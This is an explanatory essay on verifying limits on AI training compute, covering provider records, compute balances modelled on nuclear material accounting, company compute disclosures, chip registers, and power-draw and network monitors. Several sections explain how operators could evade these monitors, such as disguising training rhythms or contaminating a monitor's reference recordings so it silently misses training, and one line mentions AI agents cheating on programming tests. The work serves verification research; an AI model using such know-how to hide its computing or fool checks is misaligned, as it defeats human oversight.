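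A provider's reports are less trustworthy if it has invested in the developer. Suppose the provider owns 10% of the developer, and a forbidden training run would raise the developer's value by $1 billion. The provider's stake would gain $100 million, more than three times what the provider would lose by leaving job A off the bill. Heim and colleagues warn that close partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both profit from rapid progress. Their 2024 examples were OpenAI's ties with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon. The US Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into such partnerships that January, but it was concerned with competition.

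When the developer and the provider are the same company, the provider's records are not an independent check. Google trains models in its own data centres, so a report from its cloud division would be another declaration by Google. There may not be a real bill to compare it with, because one division can charge another whatever the company decides. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that use their own chips, so that no company could avoid them by calling its computing internal. That would ensure that records existed, but the company would still be reporting on itself.

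For linked companies, Heim and colleagues suggest closer outside scrutiny and a scheme to protect whistleblowers. In the longer term, they would consider licensing providers, possibly tied to access to advanced chips, and limiting the partnerships that most tempt companies to collude. A licence gives a provider more to lose from a false report, so it increases the penalty (F) in the earlier condition for cheating. It barely raises the chance of detection (p) unless someone outside the company also inspects the records or measures the computing.

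### Combining several providers' records

Many developers use more than one provider, and each provider's records cover only its own share. If one supplies 6 × 10^24 FLOP for a model and another supplies 5 × 10^24, only the total reaches the EU's threshold. Someone therefore has to combine the records. Seferis and Fist (2026) conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that authorities could probably detect training spread over several providers if the providers pooled information about large jobs.

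Records from different providers would have to be comparable before they could be added together. Providers would need to calculate FLOP the same way and use the same identifier for a customer and its subsidiaries. They would also have to mark chips that they rent from one another. If one provider leases 5,000 chips from another and rents them to a developer, both will log the same chip-hours, and a simple sum would count them twice.

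Avellar and Grunewald suggest a shared platform like the ones banks use to exchange information about suspected fraud. But some of the largest providers also develop AI and could use such a platform to learn how much computing their rivals had bought. It would be safer for each provider to send its records to the regulator, which could add them up without showing any company the others' figures.

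## Can a company's whole computing budget be accounted for?

If a provider's records match a developer's declaration of a training run, an auditor can be fairly confident that the run took place as described. But the developer may have done another run on other chips, or on the same chips in a different month, without declaring it. To enforce a cap, an authority has to establish that there were no undeclared runs, which accurate records of the declared ones can't show.

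War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares this problem with one in arms control. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Each government chose its number by deciding how much doubt it could accept, not by asking a seismologist. They didn't agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

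An authority can reduce doubt about hidden training runs by accounting for everything a company's chips did. A compute balance compares the compute available to the company in a period with the total of its declared uses. If verified uses take up nearly all the available compute, little is left for a hidden run.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

Nuclear plants have long kept accounts of this kind for uranium and plutonium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check them for signs that a state has diverted material to weapons. For each period, the operator calculates

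material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480. It should have 220 left. At the end of the year the staff measure 217, so 3 kilograms are unaccounted for.

The missing 3 kilograms may have been stolen, may be stuck in the pipes, or may never have existed because an instrument read high. Inspectors therefore compare the gap with the error they would expect from the measurements. Suppose the standard errors (the typical sizes of the errors) in the four quantities are 0.5, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.5 kilograms. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the inspectors add the squares of these figures and take the square root of the sum, which gives an expected error of about 2 kilograms. A gap of 3 kilograms is unremarkable. If every measurement were four times as precise, the expected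 error would be about 0.5 kilograms and the same gap would need an explanation.

A large gap in the accounts can appear even when no material has been diverted. By 1994, about 70 kilograms of plutonium had built up inside equipment at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. That is enough for more than eight bombs, using the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each. Material accounting also works less well as plants get bigger. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and can account for it to within 1%, the expected error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. At such plants, the IAEA supplements the accounts with cameras and seals.

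### A month of chip-hours

The auditor needs a ledger of the company's chips. It starts with the chips the company has at the beginning of the period, adds those it receives or rents, and subtracts those it sells, scraps or leases to others. The auditor then multiplies the number of chips by the hours the company controlled them to get the chip-hours available. A company can't save unused chip-hours for later, so the account of chip-hours has no opening or closing balance.

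Suppose a developer has 100,000 Nvidia H100s for 30 days, which gives it 72 million chip-hours. The auditor confirms the following uses:

| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Available | 72 |
| Serving customers | 36 |
| Declared training run | 15 |
| Research experiments | 11 |
| Idle or under repair | 6 |
| Total explained | 68 |
| Unaccounted remainder | 4 |

At the H100's 16-bit peak rate and 40% utilisation, the remaining 4 million chip-hours provide about 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is over half the EU's threshold of 10^25 and more than five times the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. About 5,600 chips could do that much computing in a month, and the whole cluster could do it in 40 hours.

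As with plutonium, whether the gap is suspicious depends on the expected error. Suppose the standard errors are 0.7 million chip-hours for customers, 0.15 million for the training run, 0.3 million for experiments and 0.6 million for idle time. Combined in the same way, they come to about 1 million. The gap is four times that, so the auditor should ask for an explanation, which might be that staff didn't log jobs that crashed. But 1 million chip-hours would amount to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company could hide a run above the treaty's cap in a gap no larger than the expected error.

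Small gaps can also add up, and a remainder of 1% every month would total about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP over a year. If the gaps were only random errors, some months would show a shortfall and others more declared use than the chips could have supplied. An auditor who keeps a running total can therefore notice a gap that is always in the same direction.

The ledger needs exact dates as well as chip counts. A developer that began the month with 90,000 chips and switched on another 20,000 halfway through would also have 72 million chip-hours. If the new chips had started running ten days earlier than the ledger showed, the account would omit 4.8 million chip-hours, more than the gap in the example.

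A balance can also add up and still be false. If the developer records 4 million chip-hours of secret training as work for customers or as idle time, the remainder is zero. Idle time is especially hard to check from logs because an idle chip produces nothing to inspect. An auditor therefore needs evidence for every large entry.

### Disclosures that an auditor can check

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute, for example between AI research, safety research and serving customers. To verify the reports, outside auditors would have to check both that the compute they can see is used as the company says and that the company has no other compute. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, sees the disclosures as a first step towards slowing AI development.

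Lifland argues that nearly any slowdown short of switching off the chips would need these checks, even if its rules don't mention compute. To verify Amodei's promise to keep a new model out of capability research for 14 days, for example, an auditor would need a complete list of internal jobs and evidence that nobody used the model for such research through the company's public service and brought the results back in.

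The argument is less convincing for a rule that only delays or caps large training runs. An auditor enforcing such a rule has to identify the large jobs and show that the remaining compute couldn't fit another, so it matters little whether a small job was for safety or product design. Lifland replies that delaying training runs alone would be much less effective. Researchers would keep improving their algorithms during the delay, and the company could apply all the improvements at once when the run went ahead, which might cause a sudden jump in capability. Others could steal the unused ideas in the meantime. To slow algorithmic progress too, a rule would have to limit the compute for experiments, and an auditor would then need to know what each job was for.

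A week after Lifland's essay, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explained how the disclosures would work. Each company would record all its jobs in a database, with the chip-hours each one used, the type of chip and the dates. The other fields depend on the kind of job:

| Kind of job | User | What the job used | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
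| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Access key | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether it feeds into training, and any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens, transcript | Jobs it monitors |

If an AI agent launched 500 experiments, an auditor could use the links to trace them back to a single project. To help check a promise like Amodei's, the auditor could search the model field for internal jobs that used the new model. Some customers have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the company keeps no copy of their text. The database would hold no transcripts for these customers, so an auditor would have to judge their jobs from the other fields.

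Companies use several types of chip, so the next step is to convert all the chip-hours into a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent. The conversion ratio can change the result a lot. Suppose a company uses 50,000 H100s to serve customers and 20,000 newer chips for research. Research takes 50% of the compute if each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, and 62% if each counts as 4. Both ratios may be reasonable, because a chip's advantage depends on the work it does. The UN Scientific Advisory Board names operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as possible measures of compute, and a new chip may improve on one much more than another. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios.

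AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would also estimate its idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new racks that it hasn't started using. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a company that isn't slowing down:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
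| Serving customers, where the results don't feed into training | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results do feed into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In their example of a company that has slowed down, capability work takes 20% and customers 51%.

The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that it had classed as non-capability work, so that outsiders could judge whether it had classed them correctly. These projects would be chosen at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked.

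Dean and Larsen want the reports to carry legal consequences. Companies could begin by including them in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later put them in financial filings or publish them under a law with serious penalties. Directors would then have good reason to check the figures themselves. Dean and Larsen accept that executives might still lie, staff might deceive their managers, and a company might formally satisfy the categories while defeating their purpose.

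### What an error of 6% would allow

In the last step, an outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their method would be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under a real limit would have strong reasons to exploit its weaknesses. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure. This is a forecast for a proposed system, and it assumes that companies would accept the stricter audits.

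If the 6% error refers to a company's total compute, an audit could still confirm a large shift. A company that reported cutting its capability work from 66% to 20% might really be at 26%, which is still a big reduction. But Lifland also gives the example of a 10% cap on compute for AI research, and a company that reported 10% might be using 16%. In the month of 72 million chip-hours, a 6% error is 4.3 million chip-hours, or about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. An audit with that error couldn't enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP on single training runs unless other evidence ruled out a hidden run.

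### Where does safety research end?

An auditor can count chip-hours exactly and still disagree with the company about what they were used for. Suppose researchers build a test that catches AI agents cheating on programming tasks. They can use it to study deception, and the product team can use it to train a better programming agent. Dean and Larsen would class the test as capability work, because their definition covers anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They admit they can't define a sharp boundary between capability work and the other categories, but they think this doesn't matter much as long as a company can't use those categories to make large gains in capability.

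Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much as capability work than too little. They want a definition that experts can apply consistently, and they want limits on the work it covers to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their projects. Counting everything an AI company does would meet these requirements. They don't go that far because they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute for safety, and because they think customer access spreads power and lets outsiders learn what the models can do. If the boundary proves too hard to apply, they suggest removing the exemption for narrow safety work, narrow product development, or both.

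Removing the safety exemption would make the auditor's job easier, but safety research would then draw on the same limited compute as capability research. A company might cut the safety work first, which would defeat much of the purpose of slowing down.

The overlap between safety and capability research may also affect how well a fixed safety share would work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting both the services that customers lose and the delay to new capabilities. Among the rules Gan tested, committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless safety work also advances capability. A regulator who wants to set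 such a share therefore needs to know how much the two kinds of research overlap, which auditors find hard to judge.

Auditors wouldn't have to study every job. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capability research. Westover and Sheffield likewise treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This would work well for a large training run. But a research project may consist of thousands of small experiments, so an auditor would have to add up the compute used by each project's jobs before deciding which projects to examine.

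### Six per cent at Anthropic

Anthropic has published figures on how it allocates compute, including the share for safety research, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of 17 September 2026. The post also covers how much of its AI research AI performs and how well it oversees its AI agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety work received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, and about 12% of the compute used in AI-driven research.

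Together, the two percentages imply that AI-driven research used at most about half of the research compute, because its safety work alone would otherwise have exceeded 6% of the total. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the rest must have been about 4% to give the overall 6%.

The 6% figure depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the category includes alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and evaluations. Each of these can also help a company build a more capable model. Dean and Larsen's definition would count any work that does so as capability work, so the figure for the same week could be below 6%.

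The 6% is also easy to misread, because it is a share of research compute rather than of all compute. In Dean and Larsen's first example, the company puts 4% of all its compute into non-capability research. Research of both kinds takes 68%, so the same work is about 6% of its research compute. If Anthropic divided its compute similarly, its safety research would get less than 5% of the total, which is where the AI Futures Project would start its minimum. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". The figures are actually shares of research compute, and they cover safety research, which is broader than monitoring.

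A single week may be unrepresentative. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips for research, including 40,000 for one large training run and 6,000 for safety. Safety's share is 6%. If the training run stops for a week and its chips sit idle, the share rises to 10%, although nobody has done more safety work. Anthropic chose the week itself and published the result two months later. A series of consecutive reports would make it harder to pick a flattering week, and Mint says the company plans to publish its metrics regularly.

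The figure also can't show whether Anthropic is slowing down. In Gan's model, a lab can raise its safety share by moving compute from customers to safety, without changing when it reaches new capabilities. A low share doesn't prove neglect either. According to Infobae, Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

When Anthropic published the figure, it was still planning the outside check. It intends to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams and have them monitor metrics such as these. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since reviewed internal data from Anthropic and interviewed its staff. But that review examined how fast the company's AI development was advancing,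 not how it divided its compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the review was separate from the plan for outside evaluators, and accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

The 6% figure is still more useful than a general promise to take safety seriously, because it covers a specific week and a specific part of the company's compute. But to include it in a compute balance, an auditor would also need the chip-hours used to calculate it and a list of the projects it covers. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site, quotes Anthropic as saying that any leading developer could publish such metrics regularly using a public method. The developers' figures would be comparable only if they all defined safety research the same way.

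### Chips missing from the ledger

A company with 5,600 undeclared chips at another site could still present computing accounts that balance perfectly, even if auditors verified every job in its database.

Nuclear inspectors discovered this problem in Iraq. Until 1991 they mainly checked the material that Iraq had declared, so they missed its work towards a bomb with undeclared material and facilities. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement. In states that adopt it, inspectors can visit undeclared locations and take samples to check for traces of nuclear work.

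Governments could build an inventory of chips by tracking them from the factory. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a proposal called Plan A, under which chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. If factories and buyers both reported each sale, an auditor could compare the two records and look for chips that left a factory but never reached a registered data centre.

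Critics have called this kind of regulation Orwellian. Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way without making them expensive, and guesses that Plan A would raise the price of chips by perhaps a few per cent. The comparison is fair for the paperwork, but a chip register would have to be more complete than one for medicines, because a chip that disappears from it can go on training models for years, while medicine is used up.

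A register that began with new sales would also miss the chips already in use, so someone would have to work out how many there were. The IAEA faced a similar problem in South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs and dismantled them by the time it accepted full inspections in 1991. Inspectors went through years of old production records to judge whether the country had declared all its enriched uranium. Chip inspectors would have to go through old records of sales, exports and disposals, and some of those records may no longer exist.

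Knowing who owns each chip isn't enough to account for a company's computing, because many developers rent chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research group estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI each use. The group runs simulations with many plausible values for the unknown quantities and gives each result as a range, in H100-equivalents, that it considers 90% likely to contain the true figure. An auditor could question a company that declared far less than the bottom of its range.

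Such a comparison would catch only large omissions. Suppose the range for a developer were 800,000 to 1.25 million H100-equivalents, and the developer had 1 million but declared 950,000. Both figures lie well within the range. But at 40% utilisation, the 50,000 undeclared chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours.

Estimates for whole countries can be just as uncertain. In April 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, estimated that more than a third of China's compute came from remote access. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses a newer model and puts the share at about a fifth as of November. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that four Chinese companies trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. An inventory of chips that Chinese companies legally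 own would miss both.

The American export rule of November 2026 may provide some of the missing records. According to ChinaTalk, the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Exporters don't need one if the buyer is headquartered in the United States, as long as they report the shipments every month. Those reports could help an auditor check how many chips an American company had received in the five countries, but they wouldn't show how many it rented from someone else there.

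Small sites are easy to overlook. San Francisco Compute, which rents out computing power from data centres it has vetted, sends its chief technology officer around the world to look for spare chips. One promising data centre in rural America turned out to be AI servers in what seemed to be a converted chicken coop, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. A larger hidden site would leave more evidence. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling, 5,600 H100s would draw about 8 megawatts, as much as several thousand American homes. The electricity company would know about such a customer but might not know what the power was for.

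War on the Rocks points out that once inspectors have identified data centres, an agreement could compel them to hand over their usage logs. But each additional inspection might reveal valuable secrets to rivals, and any restriction to protect those secrets would leave some doubt. Governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept, as they did in 1963.

The lower the limit, the more complete the inventory has to be. Running at 40% utilisation, 5,600 undeclared H100s would need about five days to reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP, 52 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25, and about 17 months to reach California's threshold of 10^26. An authority enforcing the treaty would therefore have to find such a cluster within days, while one enforcing California's threshold could take a year.

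## Can instruments outside the operator's control check a declaration?

Even after inspectors have found every data centre that a company uses and counted the chips, the job logs, the bills and most entries in a compute balance still come from the company or its suppliers. Inspectors can't tell by looking at the servers whether they are training a model or answering customers' queries. To check the logs, they need an instrument whose readings the operator can't edit.

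Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the options for a treaty between rival states, drawing on the literature and 18 interviews with experts. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence, which inspectors could use both to check declared computing and to look for undeclared computing:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
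| Security features in the chips | Records that the chips keep of their own activity | States may not trust the chips' suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data that the chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power and other physical readings, combined with re-runs of declared work | Someone must make and install the sensors and build trusted computers for the re-runs |
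| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, and that several together would make up for each other's weaknesses. The last three need no new technology, so states could start with them, though nobody knows how well they would work. The first three should give more exact evidence, but a determined state could probably evade them until researchers solve many technical problems.

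The layers are also meant for large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of chips running for several months. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 Nvidia H100s would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months. That is four times the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so the layers may miss smaller projects that still exceed the cap.

### From watts to FLOP

Every computing operation uses energy, and an inspector can meter a power cable without touching the computers. A meter outside the site reveals little. An electricity company may not know what a large customer uses its power for, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an operator could avoid the company by generating its own power.

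Inside a known data centre, the inspector might hope to convert the reading into FLOP:

energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead

Energy readings are hard to interpret because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values of the numbers being multiplied. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100. In 16-bit arithmetic, an operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An inspector who can't tell low-energy work from high-energy work has to accept any reading in that range as consistent with an honest declaration. If the declared work was low-energy, the rest of the measured energy could have powered something else.

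Let h be the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses. The cheapest hidden operations, in 8-bit arithmetic, took 0.51 picojoules, so the energy reading allows hidden work of up to

h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

as a multiple of that capacity. The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the overhead, which is the power the chip draws for everything except arithmetic. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Because 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast, that limit is 2 × (1 − h). The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. In the worst case, then, the meter can't rule out more hidden operations than the chip could perform if it did nothing but 16-bit work for the whole period.

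Perhaps no real schedule can reach that worst case. But Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity in a run that drew the same energy as an honest one, so the true figure for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16.

An inspector who knows more can lower the bound. Re-running the declared work and measuring its energy would lower it to 0.34, but the inspector would also need to know the chip's clock speed, and no independent way of measuring that is ready for use. Further assumptions, including that any hidden work resembles two AI workloads that the researchers measured, lower the bound to 0.059. If that share also applied to 10,000 H100s, it would still allow about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden work in a month, which is over the draft treaty's cap. It might not apply, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips, using the chips' own energy counters, and have no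 formula for a whole data centre.

### The rhythm of a training run

Power readings may be better at showing what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, roughly once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with this cycle.

The same three researchers wrote software that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down, and tested it on simulated readings from a whole-facility power meter (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*). It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

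They then simulated eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only one defeated the software, and only in extreme forms. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a test that combined a whole day's readings still caught at least 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In small experiments on a real chip, training disguised this way needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result, so a developer who used it to evade a cap would waste much of its computing.

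The software detects a rhythm, so other machinery with a similar cycle would also trigger it. It also doesn't estimate the FLOP in a run. Kimpson and colleagues had no readings from a real data centre, where batteries or power supplies might smooth out the signal.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used real hardware, but only one chip. They clamped a current probe around the supply cables of an Nvidia H200, a later version of the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%, and tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the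 disguised runs for three of the disguises, but only between 48% and 88% for the fourth. An extra rule aimed at that disguise raised the figure to at least 98%, though a new disguise might need another rule.

A regulator would also want to know how often such a detector wrongly flags an honest operator. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 taxonomy of 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement methods, Ansari found no published study that gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Ansari considered power meters ready for spotting large clusters of chips but thought regulators shouldn't base decisions on them until someone had measured those rates. The simulations gave some false-positive rates in October, and an experiment in November gave the first detailed ones from hours of continuous recording.

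### A monitor that knows only the permitted work

In that experiment, reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) taught software to recognise the permitted work and flag everything else, whereas the usual method is to teach it to recognise training. Scher and Thiergart had suggested Kimpson's approach in their report on verification. It is attractive because the inspector doesn't have to foresee every way of disguising training.

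Kimpson clamped a probe around the supply cable of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. The hypothetical operator had declared three activities: reading customers' prompts, generating answers and idling. Software divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 measurements of the signal's shape that did not depend on how much current the chip drew.

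A statistical model called an isolation forest then scored the windows. It splits the data at random, repeatedly, and gives high scores to windows that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. Kimpson fitted it only to recordings of the three permitted activities, then set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in a second set of permitted recordings scored above it.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor on a separate day's recordings, with a new window every second and an alarm whenever three out of five consecutive windows were suspicious. The recordings included episodes of training, from five seconds to four minutes long, hidden among declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3.0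 seconds. In 47 of these, an alarm was already on when the episode began, and Kimpson counted them as detected because the monitor had flagged few windows between episodes. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

A conventional detector that had learned from examples of training on the same chip also found all 188 episodes, so the new method wasn't clearly more sensitive. But when the examples came from separate recordings, a detector that Kimpson built to Gargiulo and Kulp's design caught only 0.6% of the windows in the best-hidden run.

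These are very good results from a small test. The AI model had 168 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and ran on a single chip. None of the disguises was designed to beat this monitor, and Kimpson didn't include the one that had given Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble. The 99.9% figure comes from recordings Kimpson used while developing the method. Only the false-alarm rates and the continuous monitor's results come from the separate day.

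### How a monitor can fail silently

The monitor depends on reference recordings of permitted work, which define what is normal. The inspector has to make these recordings on the operator's chips while the operator controls the software, so a dishonest operator could interfere.

Some mistakes in the reference would soon show an inspector that something was wrong. When Kimpson left idling out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle.

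Secret training during the recording has the opposite effect. The threshold is the score that 5% of the reference windows exceed, and training windows score high. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 permitted windows that set the threshold, making training 5% of the total. The threshold rose into the range of the training scores, and the monitor missed the best-hidden run completely. A higher threshold also means fewer false alarms on permitted work, so the monitor would seem to the inspector to be working better than before.

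Training can also contaminate the recordings used to set the monitor's baseline for normal activity. When training made up 7% of those recordings, the monitor no longer flagged any part of a later run of ordinary training.

An honest inspector can also set the monitor's threshold too high by mistake. In another test, Kimpson fitted the model only to recordings of answer generation, but set the threshold using recordings that also included idling. The model registered idling as abnormal because it had not been fitted to it, and this raised the threshold. The monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes.

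A lack of alarms therefore isn't evidence that the operator is honest. The inspector has to test the monitor, for example by running some known training and checking that it raises an alarm. This test would have exposed the inspector's mistake, because the blinded monitor flagged only 0.17% of known training. It wouldn't have exposed the 18 added windows, because with those in the reference the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training while missing the best-hidden run, so a useful test has to use training that is as hard to detect as the cheating the inspector wants to catch.

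Kimpson also recommends that inspectors witness the recording and spread it over several sessions. A short reference from a single day flagged 29% of permitted answer generation on other days.

### Eleven thousand alarms an hour

If a rate of one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours held across 100,000 chips, inspectors would receive about 11,000 alarms an hour, or about three every second.

The rate is very uncertain because it depends on a single alarm, which occurred while the chip was idle. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and ran permitted inference for only 28 minutes, during which the monitor raised no alarm. That result is consistent with any rate up to about 6.3 alarms an hour. At that upper limit, 100,000 busy chips would produce 630,000 alarms an hour, but the real number could also be far below 11,000.

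A single alarm also proves very little, because it shows only that the chip did something unlike the reference, which needn't be training. Undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. An incomplete declaration can also cause alarms. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the model flagged every window of it. The model also flagged a training program that discarded all its results and so never improved an AI model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which obliges inspectors to ask questions but doesn't establish a violation.

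Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once, since a large hidden run would affect thousands of chips together. If false alarms occurred independently, at 11,000 an hour and for ten seconds each, about 30 of the 100,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment, and a hidden run on 5,600 chips would stand out clearly. But a software update or a sudden change in customers' requests could set off false alarms on thousands of chips at the same time, and an experiment on one chip can't show how often that would happen.

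### Recording the traffic and re-running a sample

Neither power nor current shows which model a chip was running. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit AI safety group, proposes recording the data that enters and leaves the servers and checking parts of it later. It would work like this:

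1. Devices on the network cables copy the traffic and calculate a hash of each piece. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and that doesn't reveal what the data says. Only the hashes leave the building.
2. The operator stores the traffic and lists the work that produced it.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers on the site.
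4. Those computers repeat the declared work and compare the result with the recorded traffic.
5. Both sides see the verdict as it leaves the sealed area, so neither can change it or add a secret message.

If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the job, or a machine may have made an error. Even when the operator is honest, a re-run can differ slightly, because chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order. Cankaya points to software that keeps the order the same and gets identical results from several types of Nvidia chip.

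Random sampling reduces how much an inspector has to check. The company in the earlier compute balance had 72 million chip-hours in a month, and a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 1% of them. If the inspector picked 500 random slices of chip time, the probability that at least one fell within the hidden run would be 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. That slice would expose the run only if its traffic showed something the declared work couldn't explain.

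An inspector could re-run declared training in a similar way. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, and the inspector would start from one copy, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether it produced the following copy. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 70,000 chip-hours, or three days on 1,000 H100s. The inspector could count the operations in each stretch directly, which would settle most arguments about utilisation. According to Baker and colleagues, one unsolved problem is how to detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

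Cankaya assumes that the two sides are rival governments and that neither trusts any chip it didn't make. This distrust is reasonable. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors, which adds no parts and is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for checking warheads, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

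Cankaya therefore wants at least three sets of checking computers from different supply chains. The operator, the inspector and a third party would each trust a different set. A result could leave the sealed area only if all the sets agreed. Both sides would need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as a splitter that copies a beam of light through fused glass fibres. Guards, cameras and surprise inspections would protect the rest.

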